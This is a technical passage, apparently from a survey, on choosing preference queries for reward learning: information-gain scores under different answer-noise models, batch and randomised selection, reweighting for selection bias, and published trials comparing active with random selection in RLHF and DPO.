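Bıyık and colleagues instead average the EIG over possible values of β. This requires a fresh set of reward samples for each value, so 100 values with 100 samples each would require 10,000 samples. They also tried a faster version that treats β as something to learn alongside the reward, and they note that this should reduce performance because only the reward matters.

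The faster version can also reintroduce queries that compare identical clips. Suppose the learner doesn't know δ, the smallest reward difference that the person notices, and considers every value from 0 to 2 equally likely. The larger a person's δ, the more often they answer "About Equal" to identical clips, so the answer provides information about δ. This gives identical clips a combined score of about 0.11 nats, even though the answer provides no information about the reward. In simulations with 100 users whose δ was unknown, the faster version still learned more quickly with an "About Equal" option than without one, so the benefit of the extra answer outweighed any queries wasted this way. Knowing δ improved the results further.

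### Noise that depends on the pair

A single β also assumes that equal reward gaps are equally easy to judge. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, argue that people compare two items unreliably both when the items are nearly identical and when they have too little in common. In their model, items and the user's ideal are points in a space, the user prefers the item closer to that ideal, and the noise in judging an item grows with its squared distance from the ideal.

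Suppose the learner wants to know whether the ideal lies one unit to the left or right of a midpoint, and the two items lie on opposite sides of the midpoint at equal distances. In the table, both models predict that 88% of answers will be correct when each item is one unit from the midpoint.

| Distance of each item from midpoint | EIG with constant noise | EIG with distance-dependent noise |
|---|---|---|
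| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.036 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.036 |

A learner that assumes constant noise asks about the most distant items it can find. If the new model is right, the score for that question is 19 times too high. The experiments mainly compare ways of finding good queries under the new model, so they are weak evidence about whether people behave as it assumes.

Getting details of the noise model wrong may not matter much. In *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons*, Canal, Massimino and colleagues simulated people searching for food they liked in a seven-dimensional space. The simulated answers had Gaussian noise, but the learner assumed logistic noise. It also wrongly assumed that answers become noisier when two items are far apart. Choosing questions by information gain still did better than two rival methods over 40 questions, averaged across 50 trials.

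This was a fairly gentle test, though. Gaussian and logistic noise give almost the same choice probabilities once their scales match, differing by at most about one percentage point. The wrong assumption about distance made the learner favour pairs about half a unit apart. But under the true noise, the probability of each answer depended only on the boundary halfway between the two items, so favouring one distance did little harm as long as the pool offered suitable boundaries at that distance. Canal and colleagues didn't report how the learner would have done with the correct noise model in the same test. Their result suggests that the exact shape of the noise matters less than its size, but it doesn't contradict the large errors in the β example.

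### Answers that ignore some features

People may also overlook part of what they are comparing. This is worse than random noise because it pushes the answers in a consistent direction. Suppose robot route A stays further from a laptop than route B but passes closer to a person. Two reward models both give A 2 points for the extra distance from the laptop, but one subtracts 1 point for passing closer to the person and the other subtracts 3. If people weigh both features, A's reward minus B's is +1 under the first model and −1 under the second, and with β = 1 the question has an EIG of 0.111 nats.

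If the true cost is 1 and this user looks only at the distance to the person, they will choose route B 73% of the time. The learner assumes that the user also considered the laptop, so it treats each choice of B as evidence that the cost is 3. After ten similar questions, the odds would typically be about 100 to 1 in favour of the wrong reward model.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, deal with this by giving each feature of each query its own β:

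P(A preferred to B) = logistic( Σ βₗ wₗ [φₗ(A) − φₗ(B)] )

where φₗ is the amount of feature l and wₗ is its weight in the reward. A β of zero means that the person ignored the feature. The robot first works out which features earlier demonstrations taught badly. It then tells the user which of these features to focus on, sets β to zero for the others, and uses the same values to compute the EIG. Two trajectories that differ only in the ignored features then score zero.

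The robot also uses its diagnosis to change the starting distribution over rewards, keeping what it learned well from the demonstrations and discarding what it learned badly. This change alone improved the reward by 13.0% after 5 questions in simulation and by up to 30.8% in one setting. When the robot had learned one feature badly, using explanations to direct the person's attention to it helped at first, but performance later declined. An answer about one feature doesn't show how much of another the person would give up for it. As the estimated weight of the explained feature grew, the limit on the total length of the weight vector also forced the other weights down.

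In a study with 12 people and 10 questions per task, the new starting distribution and the explanations each improved the learned reward (p < 0.001), and combining them helped more than their separate effects would predict. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer. The experimenters gave the robot the correct list of badly taught features, so the study didn't test what happens when the diagnosis is wrong. Some participants disliked focusing on one feature. One said they "liked balancing" the features, and a person who keeps balancing them will violate the assumption that the other β values are zero. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's attention as the robot learns, but haven't tested this.

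### Robust versions of the EIG

When nobody knows how the answer model is wrong, another option is to choose questions that would remain useful under a range of errors. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* sets this up as a game. The experimenter chooses an experiment, and an opponent changes the joint distribution of parameters and answers to make it as uninformative as possible. A limit on the KL divergence from the assumed distribution restricts the opponent. The resulting score is called Sibson's α-mutual information:

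robust EIG = −[α / (1 − α)] ln Σₐ ( average over reward models of P(a | r)^α )^(1/α)

As α approaches 1, this becomes the ordinary EIG. Lower values assume a stronger opponent. The score can be applied to the first and third pairs from the β example, where the learner assumes β = 3 and the real value is 0.5:

| α | Gap ±1, even split | Gap ±4, 85–15 split |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary EIG) | 0.50 | 0.42 |
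| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 1/6 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| True EIG | 0.03 | 0.18 |

The order becomes correct when α is below about 0.29. The method also raises each answer's probability to the power α in the posterior update. With α = 1/6, an answer to the ±1 question moves the posterior to 62–38, just as it would with the real β. But this value works because the assumed β is six times too large, which a real learner wouldn't know. The paper treats α as a subjective choice that the experimenter makes before seeing any data.

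A poor choice of α can be worse than no correction. One of the paper's tests divides 100 participants between two versions of a product, and the results vary more than the model assumes. The ordinary EIG gives an average error of 0.106 in the estimated success rates. The robust score reduces this to 0.071 with α = 0.147 but increases it to 0.120 with α = 0.011. In the same kind of test, random allocations with the more cautious update had an error of 0.090 at α = 0.115, so much of the improvement comes from the update. The paper's other main test is a linear regression, so the paper doesn't show how well the method works for preferences.

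Estimating the robust score from a limited number of samples also introduces bias, because the average over reward models is raised to a power. The score also penalises questions whose information comes mainly from an unlikely answer. If every model is certain but 5% of the posterior disagrees with the rest, setting α = 0.5 lowers the score from 0.199 to 0.100 nats, while an even split keeps its full 0.693 nats. A small ensemble already tends to neglect such minorities, and the robust score would make this worse.

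## How score errors shape selection, batches and later rounds

A learner with 10,000 candidate queries asks only the highest-scoring ones, whose scores often have large positive errors. It then uses the answers to compute the next set of scores. Some errors disappear in the process, but others leave permanent gaps in the dataset.

### Picking the highest of many noisy scores

Suppose 9,000 queries have a true EIG of 0.060 nats, and their scores have a standard error of 0.003. Another 1,000 queries have a lower true EIG of 0.050 nats, but their scores have a standard error of 0.015. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest score averages 0.071 in the better group and 0.099 in the worse group. A learner that picks the query with the highest score will therefore almost always pick from the worse group. If it takes the top 100 scores as a batch, about 95 will come from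 the worse group, which makes up a tenth of the pool.

Noise this uneven is common, because a score that depends on a few reward models that disagree with the rest varies more between samples than one that reflects an even split. Subtracting two standard errors from every score doesn't fix the example, since the best-looking scores become 0.065 and 0.069. Subtracting three restores the right order, but it also penalises every query with a noisy score, including those worth asking.

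A better remedy is to rescore the top 100 queries with 25 times as many newly drawn reward models, which cuts the standard errors to a fifth. The best score in the better group is then about 0.061, and the best in the other group is about 0.057. Rescoring 100 queries adds only a quarter to the computation needed to score the whole pool, provided new reward models are easy to draw.

These figures change when one ensemble scores the whole pool, because queries about the same trait then share their errors. If all 1,000 noisy queries shared one error and the other 9,000 shared another, the worse group would score higher in only about 26% of rounds. But when it did, all 1,000 of its queries would outrank the other 9,000 and fill the batch. An ensemble that keeps the same members could also repeat the mistake in the next round. Real pools fall between fully independent and fully shared errors.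 If the noisy queries concern 20 traits with independent errors, their highest score averages 0.078, which still beats the better group most of the time.

Independent noise can be useful. In *BatchBALD*, Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019) used dropout to select images for labelling. When they scored images jointly, they switched off the same parts of the network for every image, which made the scores more comparable. They let the dropout vary when scoring images one at a time, because the extra noise usually improved the results. The noise probably helps by spreading a batch over different kinds of image.

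### Batches and near-duplicates

Projects usually collect answers in batches, since retraining after every answer is slow and many people can answer at once. The simplest method takes the queries with the highest individual scores, which maximises the sum of those scores. But that sum counts information twice when two queries would reveal the same thing.

When two equally likely reward models predict 0.9 and 0.1 for a query, its EIG is 0.368 nats. Two copies of the query have a combined score of 0.736, more than the 0.693 nats there are to learn about which model is right. Their true joint EIG is 0.514, so the second copy adds only 0.146. A question about an unrelated trait, with predictions of 0.8 and 0.2, would add 0.193. A joint score would therefore select the unrelated question, but summing individual scores selects the copy because 0.368 is higher than 0.193.

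BatchBALD uses the joint score, which is the mutual information between the reward and all the answers in the batch:

joint EIG = H[all answers] − average over reward models of Σ H[answer i, given the reward model]

BatchBALD builds the batch one query at a time, each time adding the query that most raises the batch's joint EIG. Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal proved that the resulting batch has at least 63% of the joint EIG of the best possible batch. They then tested the method on a set of handwritten digits with three slightly different copies of every image. With batches of ten, selecting by individual scores did worse than random choice, while BatchBALD still performed well. On the ordinary digits, BatchBALD needed a median of 200 labels to reach 95% accuracy, while selecting by individual scores needed 250.

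The same problem appears in language-model preferences. In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) selected from about 93,000 human comparisons of Reddit summaries, covering about 14,000 prompts. With the plug-in score, only about 70% of the prompts in a typical batch were distinct, and the learner did no better than with random selection. Their method, BAL-PM, adds a bonus for prompts whose embeddings in the language model are far from those of prompts already chosen. It needed 33% fewer comparisons than random selection on the Reddit data and 68% fewer on news summaries from outside the training data.

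The number of distinct prompts is only a rough measure of redundancy. Comparisons under a hundred different prompts may all test whether the person likes longer summaries, while two comparisons under one prompt may test different traits. Melo and colleagues also warn that the bonus may lead BAL-PM to select meaningless prompts if they are scattered widely through the embedding space.

Even a joint score gives little protection against duplicates when answers are noisy. If the two reward models predict 0.6 and 0.4, one copy of the query provides 0.0201 nats and a second adds 0.0193, or 96% as much. Ober, Diethe and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* where BatchBALD chooses the same noisy point twice. They treat this as a fault, but a second independent answer is informative when the first is unreliable. In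 preference learning, however, someone who sees the same pair twice will probably repeat their earlier answer. The joint score assumes independent errors, so it overvalues the repeat.

Their alternative scores a batch by the logarithm of the determinant of the covariance matrix of its predicted probabilities across the sampled models. Two identical queries make the determinant zero, which rules out any batch containing both. The determinant is also zero whenever the batch has at least as many queries as there are sampled models, so Ober and colleagues adjust the matrix to keep it usable.

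### Why a joint score cannot exceed log M

Like the reuse estimate for rankings, the joint plug-in score compares each sampled model with an average that includes that model, so it can't exceed ln M, where M is the number of sampled models. With ten models, the limit is 2.30 nats, or 3.3 bits, regardless of the number of comparisons.

Suppose every comparison in a batch concerns a different trait and is worth 0.368 nats. The joint EIG then grows in proportion to the size of the batch, and the cap determines how many sampled models the score needs:

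| Comparisons in the batch | True joint EIG (nats) | Fewest models that could give this score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.84 | 7 |
| 10 | 3.68 | 40 |
| 20 | 7.36 | about 1,600 |
| 40 | 14.7 | about 2.5 million |

With ten models, the score must be too low from the seventh comparison on. After 20 comparisons that each split the models at random, less than 0.04 nats remain below the cap, even though a question about a new trait would still yield 0.368 nats. The next pick then depends on which of the ten models are hardest to tell apart, which has little to do with what is still uncertain about the person. If the models' predictions are certain, four well-chosen comparisons can separate all ten models. Every further query then scores exactly zero, so all the remaining candidates tie.

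The cap may help explain one BatchBALD result. With 100 dropout samples, performance on the digits fell slightly when the batch size reached 40, and Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal suspected noise in the estimates. But 100 samples also limit the score to 4.61 nats, which two noise-free labels from ten classes could reach. A batch can still be useful after the score reaches the cap, because arbitrary picks are better than near-duplicates.

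*Speeding Up BatchBALD* (2023) proposes a faster approximation, 2-BALD, which adds up the individual scores and subtracts the overlap between each pair. The total is not capped at ln M, but 2-BALD can subtract too much. Three copies of a noise-free, evenly split query each score 0.693, and each of the three pairs overlaps by 0.693, so the total is zero instead of 0.693. Small samples also create overlaps by chance. With ten models that are certain of their answers, two unrelated queries appear to share about 0.05 nats, so after about 13 picks these false overlaps can cancel a new query's entire score.

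Hu and Mussmann (2025), in *Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling*, point out that the number of samples needed for an accurate joint score grows exponentially with the batch size. Their method avoids joint scoring. After adding each query to the batch, it simulates an answer, updates the model as if the answer were real, and then chooses the next query. Several copies of this process run in parallel with different simulated answers. Each update draws new posterior samples, so the method never relies on one fixed set of samples to score a whole batch. A batch of ten with ten parallel copies takes about 100 times as much computation as picking the top scores once, which is practical when each update changes only a small head on a frozen model. The method had the best results among the Bayesian batch methods they tested, but their 11 datasets involved classification,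 not preferences.

### Which errors correct themselves

Overestimated scores arguably do less lasting harm than underestimated ones, because the learner soon asks the overestimated query and the answer lowers its score. It never asks an underestimated query, so that error goes uncorrected. In the 0.9 / 0.1 example, two matching answers reduce the score from 0.368 to 0.146 and then to 0.021. If the initial score was an overestimate, the project has lost two questions.

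The argument assumes that an answer can lower the score, which isn't always true. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) studied learners that infer a reward from an expert's demonstrations and choose where each demonstration starts. They tested an earlier method by Kweon and colleagues, which picks starting points where the expert's actions are hardest to predict, on a grid with a "jail" square that the expert can't leave. All five actions have the same effect there, so the expert chooses at random and the entropy of its action stays at the maximum of 1.61 nats. The method started every demonstration in the jail square and learned nothing useful. Two methods based on information gain found the best behaviour within 10 demonstrations in all 16 runs.

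Entropy scores have the same fault in preference learning, because a person's choice between two equally preferred options stays unpredictable no matter how many answers the learner has collected. Even if the program removes each pair from the pool after asking about it, the learner can move on to another near-tie. Dropout scores can also stay high after many answers, as described earlier.

Errors from sampling noise don't correct themselves either. In the pool of 10,000, asking one of the noisy queries doesn't reduce the noise in the other 999, so the learner keeps choosing from the worse group.

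A score can also fall for the wrong reason. Suppose the two reward models predict 0.9 and 0.1 for a series of similar pairs, but the person has no preference and answers at random. After one answer the posterior is 90–10, and half the time the next answer returns it to 50–50. On average it takes four answers for one model to get two answers ahead. The posterior is then 99–1 and the score is only 0.021 nats, so the learner stops wasting questions on these pairs, but it is almost certain of a preference that the person doesn't have.

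Neglect isn't always permanent. If the learner draws new reward models each round, a later sample may include the minority that an earlier one missed. Answers to related questions can also raise a neglected query's score. Suppose 5% of the posterior disagrees with the rest on a query, and every model assigns its predicted answer a probability of 1. On a related question, the majority gives answer A a probability of 0.9 and the minority gives it 0.1. If the person chooses B, the minority's share rises from 5% to 32%, and the true EIG of the neglected query rises from 0.199 to 0.628 nats. The chance that five new samples all miss the minority falls from 77% to 14%.

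But the learner must have some other reason to ask the related question, because a sample without the minority undervalues that question too. The learner must also be able to represent what the answer implies, because no answer will raise the score if the frozen embedding doesn't contain the relevant trait.

Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) tracked how scores change over time in *Stochastic Batch Acquisition for Deep Active Learning*. They trained a digit classifier on 20 labelled images, then added one image at a time. After about 50 additions, the ranking among the images that had started in the top 1% had partly reversed, apparently because the classifier had by then seen similar ones. Images at the bottom kept scores near zero throughout. These low scores fit the argument but don't prove it, since those images may really have been uninformative.

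The same experiments suggest using small batches early. When Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues froze the scores at 20 labels and kept selecting from them, accuracy matched that of one-at-a-time selection until about 40 labels and then fell behind. When they froze the scores at 120 labels, the next 50 selections worked as well as if they had updated the scores after each one.

### Skewed data and reweighting

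Selection also changes the mix of questions in the dataset. A learner that selects for disagreement collects unusual and difficult comparisons, so the average error on its data overstates the error on the whole pool.

Choosing questions with inaccurate scores need not bias the posterior if one of the reward models is correct. The choice depends only on earlier answers, so it multiplies the probability of the data by the same factor under every reward model, and that factor cancels in Bayes' rule. If none of the models is correct, the choice of questions can distort the result. Suppose a person prefers longer answers up to 300 words and shorter ones beyond that, but the reward model is linear in length. If the learner mostly asks about very long answers, the line will slope downwards, which is wrong for the short answers that make up most of the pool.

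Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, correct the skew by giving less weight to items that the learner was likely to select. If the pool has N items, of which the learner labels M, the m-th selection gets the weight

v = 1 + [(N − M) / (N − m)] × [1 / ((N − m + 1)q) − 1]

where q is the probability with which the learner selected that item. Suppose a project labels 1,000 out of 10,000 comparisons. If the first comparison was five times as likely to be chosen as under random selection, it gets a weight of 0.28. If it was half as likely, it gets 1.90.

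The correction works fully only if every remaining item has some chance of selection. A learner that always takes the highest-scoring item gives all the others a probability of zero, and no weight can make up for answers it never collected. If the learner can never select 5% of the pool and the average loss there is 2, the corrected estimate of the average loss will be too low by 0.1.

Choosing at random part of the time meets the requirement but makes the weights very uneven. Suppose the learner takes the highest score 90% of the time and picks at random otherwise. Each random selection gets a weight between 9 and 10, while each top-scoring one gets 0.1 or less. With these weights, 1,000 answers are worth only about 110 equally weighted ones. Selection probabilities that vary smoothly with the score give more even weights.

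In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, the weights improved linear regression but had no effect on neural networks for image classification or made them slightly worse. The researchers suggest that two biases partly cancel. A flexible network overfits its training data, which makes its error look too small, while active selection favours difficult items, which makes the error look too large. Removing only one bias can increase the total bias. They recommend the weights mainly for models that overfit little and for very unbalanced data. The weights are also usually worth using to evaluate a finished model, because overfitting to the training data no longer matters at that stage.

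These results suggest leaving the weights out when training a large neural reward model and considering them for a small linear head, although none of the tests involved preferences.

### Randomised selection as insurance

Instead of always taking the highest scores, a learner can draw queries at random and give higher-scoring ones a better chance. *PowerEvaluationBALD* (2021) makes the probability of selection proportional to a power of the score:

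P(query) ∝ score^c

Setting c = 0 gives random selection, and a very large c gives almost the same result as taking the top scores. The middle column of the table uses the pool from the start of this section. The last column uses a pool with 100 queries worth 0.300 nats and 9,900 worth 0.010, all scored exactly.

| Exponent c | Chance that the next query comes from the noisy, worse group | Average EIG when good queries are rare (nats) |
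|---|---|---|
| 0 (random) | 10% | 0.013 |
| 1 | 8% | 0.077 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.271 |
| 8 | 12% | 0.300 |
| Highest score | almost 100% | 0.300 |

A moderate exponent removes nearly all of the preference for noisy scores, because no single overestimate can dominate the selection. How much information it loses depends on the pool. When good queries are rare, c = 1 loses about three-quarters of the available information, while c = 2 loses a tenth.

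Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues compared this rule with two others. Softmax selection uses exp(c × score), and soft-rank selection uses the query's rank raised to the power −c. With c = 1, all three did clearly better than taking the top-scoring images on a set of digits with repeated images, and the power and soft-rank rules almost matched BatchBALD. Selecting 100 images from 10,000 took 0.2 seconds with these rules, compared with about 90 minutes for BatchBALD.

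These settings may not carry over to preferences. The scores of two yes-or-no comparisons can differ by at most 0.693 nats, so softmax with c = 1 makes the best comparison at most twice as likely to be chosen as a worthless one, which is close to random selection. Hu and Mussmann found randomised selection less effective without tuning, and tuning is difficult because testing each setting requires a separate set of answers. On the summary comparisons, BAL-PM consistently outperformed all three rules.

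The rules also differ in how well they guard against neglecting useful queries. Power selection never picks a query with a score of zero, so it misses any query on which all the sampled models wrongly agree. Softmax and soft-rank selection can still pick such a query. With c = 1 and a pool of 10,000, soft-rank makes 53% of its selections from the top 1% of scores and spreads the rest over the whole pool. It uses only the order of the scores, so errors that preserve the order don't change its selections, but it also ignores how much better one query is than another.

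Reserving a fixed share of questions for random selection is simpler, and the answers can also help check the scores. In the pool where good queries are rare, a 10% share reduces the average information per question by about 10%. The benefit depends on how common the neglected questions are. If comparisons that test for invented citations make up 1% of the pool, 100 random questions have a 63% chance of including at least one, and reaching a 95% chance takes about 300. For rarer traits, a more practical method is to set aside some questions for each kind of prompt or response that matters to the project, regardless of their scores.

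## What experiments show about active selection against random selection

Random selection needs no posterior and no model of how people answer, so an acquisition score is worth computing only if it does better. In several published trials, it didn't. The scores may have been inaccurate, or they may have measured the wrong thing, because an answer can be informative about the reward without improving whatever the project uses the reward for. The queries in the pool may also have been so similar in usefulness that no rule could do much better than random selection. A better estimate of the EIG would help only in the first case.

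### An early failure on Reddit summaries

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving fine-tuned a 417-million-parameter language model on human comparisons of Reddit summaries. At each step, the program drew 16 comparisons at random from a pool of 92,858 and kept the one with the highest score, until it had 4,096 answers. They tried three scores: how close the predicted probability was to 0.5, the variance of the choice probability across an ensemble, and the reward predicted by one randomly chosen ensemble member. None of the three significantly outperformed random selection over five runs.

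To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on the full dataset and used it as an oracle to answer the comparisons, so they knew the correct probability for every pair. They then trained ensembles on part of the data and checked whether the members disagreed most where the ensemble's prediction was most wrong. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with 3 members and 0.36 with 42. They concluded that poor uncertainty estimates were largely the cause. They thought the variance rule itself was an unlikely cause, because Christiano and colleagues had found in 2017 that a similar rule helped in about three-quarters of their robot and Atari tasks.

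A correlation of 0.36 is weaker evidence of poor uncertainty estimates than it looks, because even a perfect estimate predicts only the typical size of an error. A pair with a large variance can still have a small error by luck. If the errors were normally distributed and two-thirds of the pairs had a variance within a factor of 2.1 of the median, even the true variances would have a rank correlation of only 0.36 with the squared errors. The improvement with ensemble size shows that small ensembles lose some accuracy, but the test can't establish how far the largest ensemble was from the best possible accuracy.

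The trial could also have missed a modest benefit. If the EIG varies across the pool with a standard deviation of 20% of its mean, choosing the best of 16 comparisons with a perfect score would give 35% more information per answer. A score whose rank correlation with the EIG is 0.36 would give 13% more, equivalent to about 540 extra answers on top of 4,096. That gain would be hard to detect, because even after training on the whole dataset, the reward models agreed with people on only 61.8% of held-out comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval of ±3 percentage points.

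Melo and colleagues later used BAL-PM, which adds a bonus for unfamiliar prompts, to beat random selection on the same comparisons, so the pool doesn't seem to have been the problem.

### Entropy and reward margins

Oh and colleagues tested selection in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Each response's implicit reward depends on how much training has raised or lowered its probability. In their online version, the current model writes several responses to each prompt, an AI judge compares a selected pair, and the program updates the model.

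Their selection rule has two steps, and neither estimates the EIG. The program first keeps the prompts with the highest response entropy, which it estimates by averaging −ln P(response) over the sampled responses. This measures how varied the model's writing is, so a request for a poem scores high even if the model can already predict exactly which poems the person likes. From the remaining prompts, the program takes the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward, which are the comparisons whose answers the model predicts most confidently. Such comparisons usually provide little information. The trial therefore doesn't test how well information gain works or how much its approximation errors matter.

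The trial covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, with 10,000 examples for each. The four language models had between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters. The judges were three open reward models (DeBERTa, Skywork and Beaver) and three sizes of GPT-5. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred the trained model to its starting version, averaged over three runs:

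| Task, model and judge | Random | Entropy and margin |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B, Skywork | 60.9% | 61.5% |
| Harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B, Beaver | 54.9% | 75.9% |
| Helpfulness, Llama-3.2-3B, Skywork | 92.5% | 72.0% |
| General instructions, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |

Random selection had the higher average in 17 of the 27 combinations, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. Small differences are weak evidence with so few runs. If the win rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, three runs per method would often miss a real advantage of less than about 6 points.

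A model can also achieve a high win rate while failing to produce usable responses. When Gemma-2B trained against the Beaver judge, its average response length fell from 206 characters to zero within 500 steps, while its win rate rose above 70%. Oh and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. They single out Gemma-2B on harmlessness as the clearest case for active selection, because its accuracy barely changed with active selection but fell with random selection by an average of 9.6 points under Beaver and 12.4 under DeBERTa.

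However, the evidence that active selection prevents such collapses is mixed. Llama-3.2-3B with the DeBERTa judge also collapsed under random selection on harmlessness, but on general instructions it collapsed under active selection. Across all 27 combinations, average accuracy fell by more than 9 points in six under random selection and in three under active selection. The variation between runs was usually larger than the average fall, so one or two failed runs out of three may account for most of these results.

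Active selection took 181 seconds per cycle of querying and updating, 20 times as long as random selection, which took 9. The extra time is a strong objection to active selection when an AI judge answers almost immediately, but it matters less when people answer. Gleave and Irving assume that a person needs five minutes for each comparison of summaries, which is longer than the 172 extra seconds of computing.

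### Informative pairs and pairs with a large quality gap

Melikidze and colleagues come closer to a test of uncertainty-based selection. For each of about 60,000 prompts, their program chooses two of 30 responses, each written by a different language model, and an AI judge compares them. All the selection rules use the same prompts, so only the choice of pair differs. The team uses each dataset both to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter language model with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model from the same starting model. They test the reward model on RewardBench 2.

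One of the rules, InfoMax, ignores which response is likely to be better and picks the pair with the widest confidence interval for the choice probability. Despite its name, it doesn't compute the EIG. When the intervals are narrow, their width is roughly proportional to

μ(1 − μ) × (σ_A + σ_B)

where σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations of the two rewards. Squaring this gives the same factor of [μ(1 − μ)]² as the variance of the choice probability, so InfoMax also scores lopsided comparisons too low. Adding the two standard deviations also ignores the covariance between the rewards, but this does less damage here because all 30 responses answer the same prompt and share its offset.

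Two other rules look for pairs with a large difference in quality. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the highest plausible probability that one response beats the other. Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) draws a random reward for each response from within its confidence interval and takes the response with the highest draw. It then draws again and takes the lowest. The judge's scores below run from 1 to 5, and the gains are relative to the model before training:

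| Rule | Score of preferred response | Gap to rejected response | Mean gain after DPO | Gain on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.52 | 0.96 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | 3.67 | 0.51 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| DRTS | 4.75 | 2.78 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.59 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Always Qwen 3 0.6B against 32B | 4.55 | 1.63 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.008 after DPO and 0.02 on RewardBench 2 as significant. By that standard, InfoMax was clearly worse than random selection for fine-tuning but not significantly different for training a reward model. The paper's main result, matching other datasets with a sixth of the annotations, came from the rules that select for large gaps.

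These results suggest that the best questions depend on how the answers will be used. InfoMax mostly chose responses from small, older models, which the team attributes to these models being erratic and their rewards therefore hard to predict. Learning which of two poor responses is better can improve a reward model. But DPO raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and a response that scores 3.67 is a poor example to imitate. Always pairing the same small and large model, the method in the last row of the table, requires no uncertainty estimate and no judge. It produced the best chatbot but by far the worst reward model.

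Random selection was hard to beat for training a reward model. DRTS and DeltaUCB did better in the main comparison, but over five repeats their RewardBench 2 gains averaged 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as random selection's 0.278. Their DPO gains held up much better, at 0.114 and 0.101. The same pool can therefore leave little room to improve on random selection for reward modeling but a great deal for DPO.

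The ranking of the selection rules also depended on the training method. Random selection did much better relative to the other rules when the team replaced DPO with IPO or SimPO, two similar algorithms, but only with a large dataset.

### Gains with a frozen model and a linear head

Zhao and Jun report better results for active selection in a simpler setting. They froze a language model with 2 billion parameters, trained only a linear head, and selected from recorded human comparisons of chatbot responses in batches of 50. Their practical rule picks the query with the highest value of

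D − |m|

where m is the predicted reward gap and D is the distance from m to either end of its confidence interval. The result is positive only if the interval includes zero, meaning that either response could still be the better one.

Averaged over 50 different splits into training and test data, this rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than random selection and four other active methods. D-optimal design, which is meant to reduce uncertainty about all the weights together, did well early but improved slowly after that. Choosing the comparison predicted to be closest started slowly and eventually caught up. The new rule combines the two methods, because D is large where the head is uncertain and |m| is small where the predicted comparison is close.

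Zhao and Jun also used the trained heads to choose the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two independent reward models scored the chosen responses, and both gave higher average scores for the new rule than for any alternative. Some of the confidence intervals included zero, and the advantage over D-optimal design was fairly small.

A rule that always tries to narrow the widest interval wastes questions. Suppose a reward depends on 100 separate traits, each query concerns one trait, and the reward gap is 1 for 99 of them and 0.1 for the last. The rule asks about all the traits almost equally often until even the smallest gap is clear. Zhao and Jun prove that this takes on the order of d/ε² answers, where d is the number of traits and ε is the smallest gap. Their own rule stops asking about a trait once its winner is clear and needs on the order of d + 1/ε² answers. Ignoring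 constants and logarithms, the first rule needs 10,000 answers in this example and theirs needs 200.

Uncertainty is relatively easy to calculate for a linear head, so these gains are consistent with poor estimates explaining some of the failures elsewhere. But none of the rival methods used the EIG, and the trial also differed from the others in its data, goal and number of runs.

The rule has its own weakness, because it is designed to find the winner of every pair, however close. If the smallest gap in reward is 0.01, the term 1/ε² grows to 10,000. A person would choose the better of those two responses 50.25% of the time, and a chatbot that produced the worse one would lose only 0.01 in reward, so for most purposes the questions used to tell them apart would be wasted.

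### How an exact score can select the wrong question

The EIG counts all information about the reward equally. Suppose a project is training a chatbot that will only speak its answers aloud. Half of the reward models like bullet points and half dislike them. Independently, half penalise invented citations and half don't. The program can ask one of two questions:

| Question | Predictions of the two halves | EIG (nats) | Chance of the right citation policy afterwards |
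|---|---|---|---|
| Bullet points | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.368 | 50% |
| Invented citations | 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.082 | 70% |

The question about bullet points has 4.5 times the EIG of the other question, although its answer can't affect anything the chatbot does. Both scores are exact, so a larger ensemble or a better posterior would only make the program more likely to choose the wrong question.

Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, replace information about the reward with a measure of similarity, f, that the designer chooses. The best question is the one after which two reward models drawn from the posterior would be most similar on average:

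score = Σₐ [ average over pairs r, r′ of P(a | r) P(a | r′) f(r, r′) ] / P(a)

The averages use the current posterior, so the program doesn't need a trial update for each answer. In the chatbot example, let f be 1 if two reward models favour the same citation policy and 0 otherwise. The bullet-point question then scores 0.50, the chance that two models agree before the program asks anything. The citation question scores 0.58, so the program asks it.

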